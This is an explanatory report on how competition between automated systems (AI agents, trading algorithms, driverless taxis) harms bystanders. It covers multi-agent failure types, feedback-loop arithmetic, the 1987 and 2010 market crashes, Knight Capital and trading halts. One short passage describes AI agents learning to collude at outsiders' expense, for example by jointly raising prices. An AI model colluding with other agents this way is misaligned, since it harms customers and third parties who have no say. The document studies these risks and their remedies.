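# Humans as Bystanders to Conflict Among AI Agents

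## How competition between AI agents can harm people outside it

Software systems that compete with one another can harm people who have no part in the competition. The systems may be trading programs, pricing tools, content filters or the newer assistants that book, buy and write on someone's behalf. Most cases are smaller than the best-known one, the flash crash of May 2010, in which trading algorithms worsened a sudden fall in US share prices.

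In August 2024, people living beside a parking lot in San Francisco began waking at about four in the morning to the sound of driverless taxis honking at each other. Waymo, which runs the taxis, had rented the lot for them to wait in between trips. CBS News's *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors* reported the company's explanation that a new feature sounded the horn whenever another car reversed too close. The feature worked well on the street, but Waymo had not expected it to go off so often in its own lots. Every car was following the rule correctly, but the noise woke neighbours who had no car in the lot and no say in the rule. The honking could last an hour and got worse as more cars arrived, according to GovTech's *Where are Waymo robotaxis honking at all hours of the night?* Waymo changed the software, but *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Cause Noise Disturbance in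 San Francisco* (2024), in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that the noise continued despite the company's attempts to fix it and that Waymo had to promise another solution.

### Terms

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step. Most new agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes such a system as an agent because it repeatedly plans a step, acts and observes the result. Self-driving cars work in a similar way. Much of the evidence about harm to outsiders comes from older programs that follow fixed rules, called bots or algorithms.

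A bystander is someone harmed by a contest between automated systems who is neither its target nor the owner of a contestant. The spillover is the harm to bystanders. Economists call this a negative externality, and factory smoke is the textbook example. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies the idea to agents under the name "externality of action".

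The standard terms for failures between the agents themselves come from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder. The report sorts failures by how far the agents' goals agree and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal and still fail to reach it. The Waymo cars are an example, since one company owns them all and gains nothing from the noise. Hammond and colleagues also ran a small experiment on a case where the bystander would be a patient in an ambulance. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, a convention they attributed to India. Together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes,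 compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

Conflict here means an outcome, among agents whose goals are partly opposed, that leaves at least one agent worse off than necessary and none better off. Economists say such an outcome lies off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no agent can gain without another losing. This definition covers wars and lawsuits, as the everyday word does, but also cases such as two firms whose agents flood a marketplace with duplicate listings and end up with the same sales as before and higher costs. Unlike the everyday word, it excludes even fierce contests between agents whose goals are completely opposed, because every outcome of such a contest is on the frontier.

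Collusion is cooperation between agents at the expense of others, such as jointly raising prices. It can happen without anyone intending it because, as Hammond and colleagues note, a system can learn that colluding benefits it.

All of these definitions count only the agents' outcomes. The Pareto frontier leaves out bystanders, so a contest can go well for every contestant and badly for everyone else, as in collusion. Ending a conflict therefore does not necessarily end its spillover. If two sellers' agents stop a ruinous price war by agreeing on a high price, the sellers are better off but their customers pay more.

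### Neighbouring problems

An AI that turns on people is a different danger. The trouble there lies in the system's own goals, and the remedy is alignment, the work of making an AI pursue what its owner wants. Alignment does not settle a contest. As Hammond and colleagues point out, agents that each serve their owners faithfully can still come into conflict when the owners' interests diverge. (Why rational agents would ever accept an outcome that is worse for all of them is a puzzle with its own literature.)

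Misuse is also different, because a person who sends an agent to hurt someone has chosen a target. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to the people behind them, uses the operator's intent to distinguish misuse from accidental harm. Its hypothetical example of accidental harm is a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for every other user.

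In that example, a single agent is at fault, and fixing it would end the harm. But suppose a thousand shops each run a well-configured agent that sends a few thousand queries an hour to keep up with the other shops. The service would slow down just as much, and there would be no faulty agent to fix. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes the same problem in finance, where participants that respond correctly to their inputs can amplify a shock that none of them caused alone. In its test with 400 agents whose model sells when prices fall, a crash the size of the one in 2010 deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%, with no attacker and no compromised agent.

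Some specialists doubt that multi-agent risks deserve their own category. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists them separately, but one respondent called them "more a catalyst of other risks". That seems right for cyberattacks, which many agents can make worse but which someone still has to launch. The description fits less well when harm occurs even though every component works as designed.

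An owner whose own agent loses is a borderline case of a bystander. *CEO Arena* (2026) put language models in charge of eight competing firms in a simulated market, then replaced one model with a simple rule-following program to measure that model's effect. OpenAI's Sol made its firm about $132,000 better off than the program did, but left the market as a whole about $90,000 worse off. The rival hurt most was the firm run by Anthropic's Sonnet, which lost about $196,000. These are averages over only three runs, and the market was worse off in two of them. Another OpenAI model, Astra, improved both its own result and the market's.

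An owner in Sonnet's position is not a bystander, because a firm that enters a contest stands to gain from it, and its loss is a cost of competing. The distinction is less clear for someone who turns on a shopping assistant without realising that it will bid against other assistants. The people behind an owner, such as savers whose pension fund runs a losing algorithm, are much closer to bystanders than to competitors, because they did not choose to compete.

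### Two routes to harm

Competing AI agents can harm bystanders in two basic ways. They can react to each other faster than people can step in, or they can compete for, and sometimes use up, something bystanders also need.

Fast reactions do damage through a feedback loop, in which each system's output becomes the other's input. One program sells and the price drops, which triggers a second program to sell, which in turn triggers the first to sell more. Feedback loops are old, and Hammond and colleagues include arms races and ecological collapses among them. They identify speed as what distinguishes a flash crash. Competition produces this speed because a trading firm that waits for a human to approve each order loses to one that does not. Anyone who has to sell during the crash gets a lower price.

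Agents can also use up a shared resource without reacting to one another. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This is sensible for the user, but if many people do it, diners without an assistant find every restaurant full, and the cancellations leave the restaurants with empty tables that evening. The shared resource can also be a market, a computer network, or the time of a reviewer who has to read whatever the agents send in. In the Waymo lot, it was the neighbours' quiet. As far as the reports show, one honk did not trigger another. Many cars were in a small space, and the number of pairs that can come too close rises quickly, from 45 with ten cars to 300 with 25.

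The two routes often combine. When one agent starts to overuse a resource, others tend to take more before it runs out, so the agents are again reacting to each other.

### Loop gain

A short piece of arithmetic shows why some feedback loops fade and others run away. Let a shock of size s hit the loop, and let each round return a fraction g of the round before. This g is the loop gain. The rounds add up to

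s + gs + g²s + g³s + … = s / (1 − g), as long as g is below 1.

If the systems' reactions make each round's fall in price g times the size of the one before, an initial 1% fall grows to 2% in total at g = 0.5 and 10% at g = 0.9. At g = 1, every round adds another 1%. Above 1, each round is bigger than the last, so the fall grows until something outside the loop stops it. At g = 1.1, it passes 15% after ten rounds and 57% after twenty, counting the original shock as the first. If the systems counter the fall, as buyers do when they step in after a drop, g is negative and the total fall is smaller than the original shock.

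The same increase in g has a much larger effect when g is already high. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.55 takes the final fall from 2% to about 2.2%, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 takes it from 10% to 20%. A loop can therefore look harmless for years and then become dangerous after a small increase in g.

The gain determines how far the disturbance goes, but how long people have to respond depends on the length of a round, which is not in the formula. At g = 0.9, about 22 rounds produce nine-tenths of the total. That takes about three weeks if a round lasts a day, and about a fifth of a second if it lasts ten milliseconds.

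The loop gain depends on all the agents together. If one bot answers every move with 1.2 times that move and its rival answers with 0.9 times, each round trip multiplies a disturbance by 1.08, so it keeps growing even though the rival's own response is smaller than the move it answers. Adding agents can also raise the gain without any change to their code. If each agent moves by 2% of the sum of every other agent's last move, the loop gain is 0.5 with 26 agents, 0.9 with 46, and 1 with 51. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) gives the general version, in which a table of numbers, the matrix M, records how strongly each participant affects each other one, and (I − M)⁻¹ replaces 1/(1 − g). The key quantity is the spectral radius of M, which is roughly the worst-case growth per round. Like the reproduction number of an epidemic, it has a threshold at 1, below which disturbances fade and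 above which they grow.

Similarity between agents matters for the same reason. When agents react in the same way, their reactions add up instead of partly cancelling out. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that firms whose agents come from similar models and overlapping data may converge on the same strategies without colluding.

*Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) estimates something close to loop gain in a real market. It models some 24 million price changes in a heavily traded S&P 500 futures contract, from 1998 to 2010, like earthquakes and their aftershocks. The branching ratio n is the average number of further changes that each change directly sets off. The paper found that outside news accounted for about 70% of price changes in 1998 and under 30% from 2007 on. This means n rose from about 0.3 to above 0.7, so one outside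 event led to about 1.4 price changes in total in 1998 and more than three a decade later. Because n counts price changes but ignores their size and direction, it is related to g but not the same.

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud disputed this result in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013), arguing that n had been close to 1 all along. They generated artificial data in which n was always exactly 1, analysed it with a method like Filimonov and Sornette's, and got an estimate below 1 that rose steadily from 1998. They attributed the rise to the method's short time windows, which captured more of each chain reaction as trading sped up. Filimonov and Sornette replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013), where they defended their estimate of 0.7 to 0.8 and argued that features of the data, such as recording delays and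 bundled timestamps, cause serious errors in estimates of n. Both groups accept that most price changes are reactions to earlier price changes. The rise over time looks less certain, since the method can produce a rise from artificial data that has none. How close n is to 1 remains disputed, which matters because the multiplier is 4 when n is 0.75 and 20 when n is 0.95.

The model treats g as fixed, but agents that learn keep changing how they react, and they can fall into cycles or chaos that no single number describes. It also explains little about pure exhaustion, where the damage comes from the size of the demand rather than from agents reacting to each other.

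### Five kinds of remedy

Pausing the loop is the simplest remedy. A circuit breaker halts a whole system or market when it crosses a set limit, which prevents further rounds and gives people time to think. At g = 1.1, a halt after ten rounds limits the fall to 16%. The halt doesn't change g, however, so the growth can resume if the same agents return with the same reactions.

Lowering the gain addresses the cause. Hammond and colleagues suggest limiting the size and frequency of agents' learning updates, preventing agents from all updating at once, and capping the number of agents that interact. Because the formula is so steep near g = 1, a modest cut there can have a large effect, but it is difficult to know the value of g beforehand.

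A third option is to stop one participant with a kill switch. Between two bots, this ends the loop. Among many agents, it may have little effect. Switching off one of the 46 agents above lowers the gain from 0.90 to 0.88 and the final fall from 10% to about 8.3%. It also requires knowing whose agent it is, and in the price-monitoring example from *Who Owns This Agent?*, the company under load can see the traffic but not the account behind it.

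Changing the rules of the contest removes the reason for the harmful behaviour. If restaurants accepted only one booking per person per evening, an assistant would gain nothing by reserving every table in town. Such rules need enforcement, though. Gazetteer SF's *the internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (2026) reports that online businesses such as eBay are drafting policies to block AI agents, and that some users are already finding ways round them.

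The last kind makes contestants pay for the spillover, through a fee in advance or liability afterwards. Hammond and colleagues mention charges modelled on congestion pricing, which makes drivers pay to enter a crowded city centre. This approach works well for exhaustion, because each query or booking uses up a countable amount of something, but poorly for feedback loops. If 400 agents together deepen a crash and none made a mistake, it is hard to say what each owner owes. Hammond and colleagues treat liability for harm that no single system caused as an open problem.

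Who can apply these controls depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems run by one organisation, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. Waymo had the easiest case because it could rewrite the software of every car in the lot, but its neighbours still had to wait for a fix that worked. A stock exchange can bind its members through its rulebook. The open internet has no such owner or rulebook, so controls there depend on shared standards and collective action by parties that often compete with one another.

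## Program selling and the flash crash, 1987 to 2010

On Monday, 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. No news that day seemed to justify a fall of that size. Much of the selling came from investors who relied on a formula to determine when to sell.

### Portfolio insurance

Portfolio insurance was a trading formula that two finance professors at Berkeley, Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, had turned into a business in the early 1980s. Pension funds used it to keep the value of their savings from falling below a set level. Put options, which are contracts that pay out when prices fall, give the same protection, but large funds could not easily buy enough of them. Portfolio insurance imitates a put option by having the fund sell shares as prices fall and buy them as prices rise.

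In a simple version of the rule, a fund worth $100 million sets a floor of $80 million and keeps three times the difference, $60 million, in shares. If shares fall 10%, its holding drops to $54 million and the whole fund to $94 million. The fund is now $14 million above the floor, so the rule allows only $42 million in shares and the fund has to sell $12 million worth, then more if prices keep falling.

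This works for one fund because its sales are too small to move the market. But by October 1987, funds with $60 billion to $90 billion in shares were following such rules. Their combined sales pushed prices down, and the lower prices triggered more sales, the feedback loop described in the previous section.

Most of the insurers sold index futures in Chicago instead of shares. A future is a contract to trade something later at a price fixed now, and index futures are a quick and cheap way to bet on or against the whole market. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, then bought the underpriced futures and sold the matching shares in New York. They often used program trading, in which a computer sends orders for a whole basket of shares at once. Formula-driven sales in Chicago could therefore bring down share prices in New York within minutes.

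### The Brady Commission

President Reagan appointed a task force under Nicholas Brady, an investment banker and former senator. Its 44 staff worked through hundreds of interviews and millions of trades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Crunching’ the Numbers Key to Brady Mission*. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually known as the Brady Commission, traced the start of the decline to ordinary bad news the week before: a large trade deficit, rising interest rates and a tax proposal that lowered the share prices of takeover targets.

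By Friday's close the market had dropped about 10%. Under their formulas, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could work out that more selling was coming and tried to sell first. On Monday the insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, some 40% of futures volume excluding floor traders' own dealings, and nearly $2 billion of shares in New York. The commission's main conclusion was that shares, index futures and options were really one market, although different bodies regulated them under different rules.

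Small investors suffered from the congestion as well as the falling prices. Many could not sell because Nasdaq dealers had stopped answering their telephones. Nasdaq later required its dealers to take part in a system that filled small orders automatically.

It is uncertain how much of the fall the formula explains. In 1988 the finance professor Richard Roll compared 23 national markets and found that 19 had fallen by more than 20% in October 1987, although few had much portfolio insurance or program trading. The formula therefore can't have been necessary for a crash, but it could still have concentrated so much of the American decline in one day, since the insurers sold most when buyers were scarcest. Some had likened the conflicting studies to *Rashomon*, the film in which every witness tells a different story. Grundfest (1988), a commissioner at the US share-trading regulator, the Securities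 and Exchange Commission (SEC), joked in the reading list *October 19* that Zatoichi, the blind samurai, might be a better comparison.

### The first market-wide halts

The commission recommended circuit breakers that would work across all the linked markets. In testimony that June, Gould (1988) argued that narrow limits would shut markets often and disrupt the trading they were meant to protect. The exchanges chose wide limits, which took effect in October 1988. Trading would stop for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day, about 12% at the time, and for two hours if it fell 400.

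The first halt came nine years later, on 27 October 1997. By then the exchanges had raised the limits to 350 and 550 points, but the Dow had more than tripled, so 350 points was a fall of only about 4.5%. The Dow reached that limit at about 2:35 in the afternoon, and trading stopped for half an hour. When trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in about 25 minutes, which triggered the second limit and closed the market for the day. The pause had not stopped the selling, and some sellers may have hurried to sell before the next one.

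The exchanges then switched to percentages and set the first limit at 10%. They also decided that a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m. would no longer stop trading. On 6 May 2010, the steepest part of the crash began at 2:41 p.m. The Dow was down a little over 9% at its low that day, and even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading that late in the afternoon.

### Thirteen minutes on 6 May 2010

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the futures regulator, published the official account of that afternoon, a joint report, in September 2010. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote much of it in *The Flash Crash*, and some of them had worked for the CFTC on the data behind the report. All times are New York time.

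By 2:30 traders were already nervous about Greek government debt, and the Dow was down about 2.5%. Liquidity, the amount people can buy or sell without moving the price much, was low. According to the report, waiting buy orders in the E-Mini, a heavily traded future on the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already owned. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company had made another sale at least as large in the previous 12 months, using both people and algorithms that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale had taken more than five hours.

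A target of 9% of trading volume would have been cautious in a normal market. Kirilenko and colleagues report an average of about 2.4 million contracts a day for the three days before the crash, or around 5,900 a minute. At that pace the algorithm would have sold around 530 contracts a minute and taken more than two hours to finish, but on 6 May it took about 20 minutes.

The algorithm used volume as a measure of willing buyers, but volume counts every trade. If a fast trader buys a contract and sells it to another fast trader a second later, volume goes up and the algorithm sells more, even though no one new is willing to hold the contract. For this loop alone to sustain the selling, each contract the algorithm sold would have had to change hands about 11 times within the minute, since the algorithm sold 9% of volume and 9% of 11 is roughly one.

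At first the market absorbed the sales. High-frequency traders, firms whose algorithms trade in fractions of a second and hold positions briefly, built up about 3,300 contracts. Arbitrageurs also bought E-Minis and sold either shares or units of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. As in 1987, their trades spread the selling pressure from Chicago to New York.

Between 2:41 and 2:44 the high-frequency traders reversed course and sold about 2,000 contracts, and the E-Mini fell about 3%. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all volume, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The staff described this as a hot potato, with traders quickly passing the same positions back and forth. The price fell another 1.7% in those 14 seconds. By 2:45:28 buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning.

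At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini. The safeguard stops trading when waiting orders are about to push the price beyond a set range, which for the E-Mini was six index points. For five seconds traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. The exchange then reopened trading with an auction. The price steadied and began to climb, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the drop. Waddell & Reed's algorithm, which had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, sold the rest during the first part of the recovery and finished at 2:51.

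### The spread to individual shares

The pause covered only the E-Mini futures contract. Individual shares kept trading, and some of the worst prices came after the E-Mini had started to rise. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had set their systems to stop when prices moved too sharply, so that they could check for faulty data and see how much risk they had taken on. Many of these systems stopped within the same few minutes, which protected the firms but removed buyers when the rest of the market most needed them.

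Retail orders made the shortage worse. On a normal day, wholesale firms fill most small investors' orders themselves without sending them to an exchange. That afternoon, some of these firms began sending most of these orders to the exchanges, where the orders competed for the few remaining buyers.

Some sell orders ended up meeting stub quotes. Exchanges required certain dealers to quote a price at all times, and a dealer who did not want to trade could comply by offering to buy at a cent or sell at $100,000. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, cite the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 at 2:50. (One of the three is the Grundfest who compiled the 1988 reading list.)

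Exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares but trade like a single share, accounted for a disproportionate number of such prices. CFA Institute's *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash* links the extreme moves to fragmentation, the trading of the same security across many venues. Within two weeks of the crash, the SEC was working with the exchanges on trading pauses for individual shares.

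### Who lost

An investor who owned shares at 2:40 and still owned them at the end of the day lost almost nothing to the crash, because the hundreds of billions of dollars in market value that disappeared came back. The Dow closed about 3% down, but most of that decline came before Waddell & Reed's order.

People who sold before prices recovered were left with real losses, and many of them had not decided to sell that afternoon. They had left a stop-loss order with their broker, an instruction to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Someone with a $40 share might set the level at $36 and expect to lose about $4 at worst. But once the price reaches $36, a standard stop-loss order sells at whatever price is available, and for a few minutes that afternoon, that could be almost anything. Like portfolio insurance, a stop-loss order sells because the price has fallen, and it relies on someone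 being there to buy.

That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made at a price 60% or more away from the security's price at 2:40. This undid more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. Sellers got their shares back, and buyers who had bought shares in good companies for pennies lost their gains. A buyer who had already resold the shares could be left with a cancelled purchase and a sale that still stood. Some trading firms later said that this uncertainty made them reluctant to buy in such conditions.

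Sellers whose prices were just above the cutoff for cancellation did worst. For a share worth $40 at 2:40, the exchanges cancelled sales at $16 or below, so someone who sold at $15 recovered everything, but someone who sold at $17 lost $23 a share if the price returned to $40.

Such trades were a small part of the total. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that more than 98% of the roughly two billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their earlier prices, which leaves up to 40 million that did not. Mary Schapiro, then head of the SEC, said in September 2010 that the half-hour had triggered an estimated $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders. If those orders sold on average 10% below the closing price, a figure Schapiro used as an illustration, the investors lost more than $200 million. No official count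 of these losses exists.

Waddell & Reed, the big seller, also lost money. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, by the finance professor Bart Yueshen, selling in such a disrupted market cost the firm an estimated $98.6 million to $229.8 million, or between 2% and 6% of the order's value. The firm chose the algorithm, so it was not a bystander, but the savers in its mutual funds, whose money it was trading, had no say in how it sold.

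### The dispute over cause

The joint report blamed the fall on a large automated sale in a nervous market with few buyers. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that Waddell & Reed denied its trades had caused the fall. The firm was one of about 250 that had traded the E-Mini in that hour. The report's figures support both sides to some extent. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold over 80,000 contracts more than they bought, and Waddell & Reed accounted for fewer than half of those. But long-term buyers took only about 50,000. The gap of some 30,000 was smaller than the 35,000 Waddell & Reed sold, so there would have been no gap without its order if everyone else had behaved the same.

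Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the algorithm never sent orders that trade immediately and only waited for buyers. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a finding, based on the seller's own records, that about half of its orders were market orders, which take whatever price is on offer.

People suspected the high-frequency traders from the start. In a June 2010 survey that Kirilenko and colleagues cited in a presentation, more than 80% of US retail financial advisers blamed reliance on computers and high-frequency trading. In their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues tested this suspicion using trading records from over 15,000 accounts, 16 of which they classified as high-frequency traders. These traders' pattern of buying and selling hardly changed as prices fell. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts on that day or the three days before it, so they were unlikely to absorb a sale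 of 75,000.

Early drafts of the paper concluded that the high-frequency traders appeared to have worsened the fall, even though they had not started it. The published version reports only that their sale of about 2,000 contracts coincided with significant further price declines. It draws no causal conclusions, because prices and holdings influence each other. The claim that high-frequency traders made the crash worse is plausible, but it rests more on the sequence of events than on a test. The sale was also small compared with the gap of 30,000 contracts.

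Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, look instead at the links between markets. Normally, a large seller of E-Minis can in effect reach everyone who wants to buy SPY or the underlying shares, because arbitrageurs connect the markets. If the arbitrageurs withdraw, the seller has only the local buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen found that prices in these markets diverged before the worst of the fall. At the widest point, a trader could have bought E-Minis for over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY. They call their evidence suggestive. Aldrich and colleagues report Menkveld and Yueshen's estimate that the link broke at about 2:44:27, more than three minutes after the steep decline began, so the break can't have started the fall, though it could have made the last minute far worse.

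In 2015 the US government named another suspect in the crash, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis from a house in west London. He had been spoofing, which means placing orders without intending them to fill. His program typically placed four sell orders of 600 contracts each a few steps above the market price and moved them as the price moved, so that other traders would expect heavy selling. Government experts argued that this false pressure had helped cause the crash.

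Aldrich and colleagues tested the claim on the full record of E-Mini orders. In the hour before the crash, the order book did lean heavily towards sellers at the distances from the market price where Sarao's orders sat. But across 34 trading days, an extra 2,400 contracts at those distances lowered the price over the next five seconds by at most 0.000135%. They accept that they cannot rule out an algorithm that watched for such orders and withdrew because of them, and an average over mostly calm days may understate the effect in a panic. Even so, the measured effect is far smaller than the E-Mini's fall of about 5%. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, neither of which required proof that the spoofing had caused the crash. In 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already served in Britain, followed by a year of home confinement.

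Even the success of the five-second pause is disputed. The pause appears to have ended the fall, since the price fell until 2:45:28 and rose from 2:45:33, but Aldrich and colleagues found that the markets stayed out of step afterwards. SPY orders on Nasdaq normally responded to E-Mini price changes within about eight milliseconds, but for around eight minutes after the pause they showed no response.

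The same study offers another possible reason for the recovery. As the crash began, reports of some SPY trades started arriving late, so traders were seeing old prices without knowing it. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system labelled those trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could trust their data again. The study presents this idea as preliminary and allows that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not enough on its own.

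### How far was it a contest between algorithms?

The 1987 crash was hardly a conflict among automated agents. Computers calculated how much to sell, but people placed most of the orders. Portfolio insurers were following similar rules at the same time, not trying to beat one another. The closest thing to a contest was the rush by other traders to sell ahead of them.

In 2010 the high-frequency traders were competing on speed. Kirilenko and colleagues found that over the three days before the crash, these firms made about 34% of all sales that hit waiting buy orders, but 55% of those made just before a price drop. Slower traders were left holding the contracts. When every firm in such a race wants to hold as little as possible, a falling market leads them to pass contracts rapidly among themselves, as they did at 2:45.

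Waddell & Reed's algorithm was not in the race and had no rival or strategy. It would have sold the same 75,000 contracts without the race, but more slowly, because the race inflated trading volume, the only market data it used. Aldrich and colleagues find a similar pattern in a simulated market with two fast traders and one participant representing everyone else. In their model, the chance of a flash crash depends on the number of fast traders relative to ordinary investors, and prices can depart from their usual values once the ordinary investors leave.

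A large sale can do great damage without any such race. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2013) compare the 2010 crash with several other falls that accompanied heavy selling. Three days after the 1987 crash, index futures opened 20% lower on large sell orders. In January 2008, markets plunged worldwide while the French bank Société Générale was quietly selling billions of euros of futures that a rogue trader had built up. Competition between algorithms was therefore probably not the root cause in 2010, but it made the crash much faster. The E-Mini's steep fall lasted about four and a half minutes, so most investors with stop-loss orders had no time to notice the fall and cancel their orders.

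## Trading halts rebuilt and tested, 2010 to 2025

The market-wide halt was not triggered during the crash of May 2010, even though some shares traded for a cent. Over the next three years, US regulators and exchanges added protection for individual shares, lowered the size of the fall that triggers a market-wide halt, and required brokers to check orders before sending them. They also banned stub quotes, the placeholder prices at which the one-cent trades were made.

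### From single-stock pauses to price bands

The first fix came in June 2010, five weeks after the crash, when exchanges began pausing trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. As the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains, the pause began only after a trade at the extreme price had gone through, so one mistaken trade could halt trading in a share that had nothing wrong with it.

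In 2013 the exchanges began replacing these pauses with price bands, a system known as limit up-limit down, which prevents extreme trades. Nobody may trade a share too far from its reference price, which is the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes. The limit is 5% for most large companies' shares and 10% for most others, according to LULD Plan, the exchanges' website for the scheme.

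If a large company's share has a reference price of $100, its band runs from $95 to $105. Suppose a rush of selling uses up every buy order at $95 or more. Sellers are now offering shares at $95, the lowest price the rules allow, and the best remaining bid is $94.50, which is too low to trade. The share enters a limit state, which starts a 15-second clock. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $95 in that time, or the sellers cancel, normal trading resumes. Otherwise the share's home exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five.

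Trading then restarts with an auction, in which the exchange collects buy and sell orders and matches them at a single price. If that price is $93, it becomes the new reference price, and the band becomes $88.35 to $97.65.

A price band prevents sudden gaps in a share's price, but not a steady fall. A share that loses 3% every five minutes never touches its band, because the reference price follows it down, and after an hour it has lost 31%. Had a band been in place in 2010, with a reference price of $40, nobody could have sold Accenture's shares below $38 without a pause first.

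*"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, by the SEC economists Moise and Flaherty (2017), compared the bands with the earlier pauses. Under the bands, pauses became less frequent for large companies' shares and more frequent for smaller companies' shares. After a pause, prices tended to return to the old band, which suggests that many of the sharp moves came from a brief shortage of buyers or sellers rather than from news. The number of cancelled trades, which the study used as a proxy for obvious errors, did not fall. Because the study compared periods before and after the change, other changes in the market may explain part of the result. The study also found that a disproportionate share of limit states and pauses came in the first 15 minutes of the day, which mattered in 2015.

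### New limits for the whole market

The new market-wide halts also started in 2013. They are triggered by falls in the S&P 500, which covers far more companies than the Dow. A fall of 7% from the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. A fall of 20% at any time of day closes the market for the rest of the day.

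The exchanges later reviewed the system with advisers from six trading and investment firms. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes the limits as a compromise between those of 1997, which were too narrow, and those of 2010, which were too wide.

### Knight Capital and the missing kill switch

Price bands and market-wide halts both respond to prices, so they act only once damage has begun. In November 2010 the SEC also adopted a rule requiring brokers with direct access to exchanges to install controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits before they reach the market.

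Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lacked adequate controls on 1 August 2012, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician installing new software on eight servers had missed one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, and the new software reused the flag that had once switched it on. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until the customer's order was filled. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares, and it never retested the function. When the market opened, the server kept sending smaller orders without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled.

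In 45 minutes, Knight's trading system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

A kill switch on that router would have ended the problem as soon as someone used it, but Knight had no procedure for shutting the router down. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders. Senior staff saw the position growing, and technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

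A market-wide halt would have been the wrong response to Knight's error. Knight was buying some shares and selling others in similar amounts, which would have cancelled out much of the effect on an index. A halt would also have stopped every other firm from trading because of one firm's error, and the faulty router could have started again when trading resumed.

Pauses in individual shares were more useful. CMS's *SEC* (2012), a law firm's news note, quotes the SEC's head, Mary Schapiro, crediting them with limiting the impact. But they did not prevent all the harm to others. In 75 companies' shares, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of trading and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half, and the price moved by over 10%. Some investors who traded during those 45 minutes got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better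 ones. A single faulty program caused these effects, without any contest between algorithms.

### A thousand halts in one morning

On Monday, 24 August 2015, fears about China's economy spread to the US market. The S&P 500 fund SPY opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35. Five minutes later it was back above its opening price. These figures come from an SEC staff study that Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints in part.

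The price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses that day. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds, an average of more than three pauses each. About 80% of such products had no pauses.

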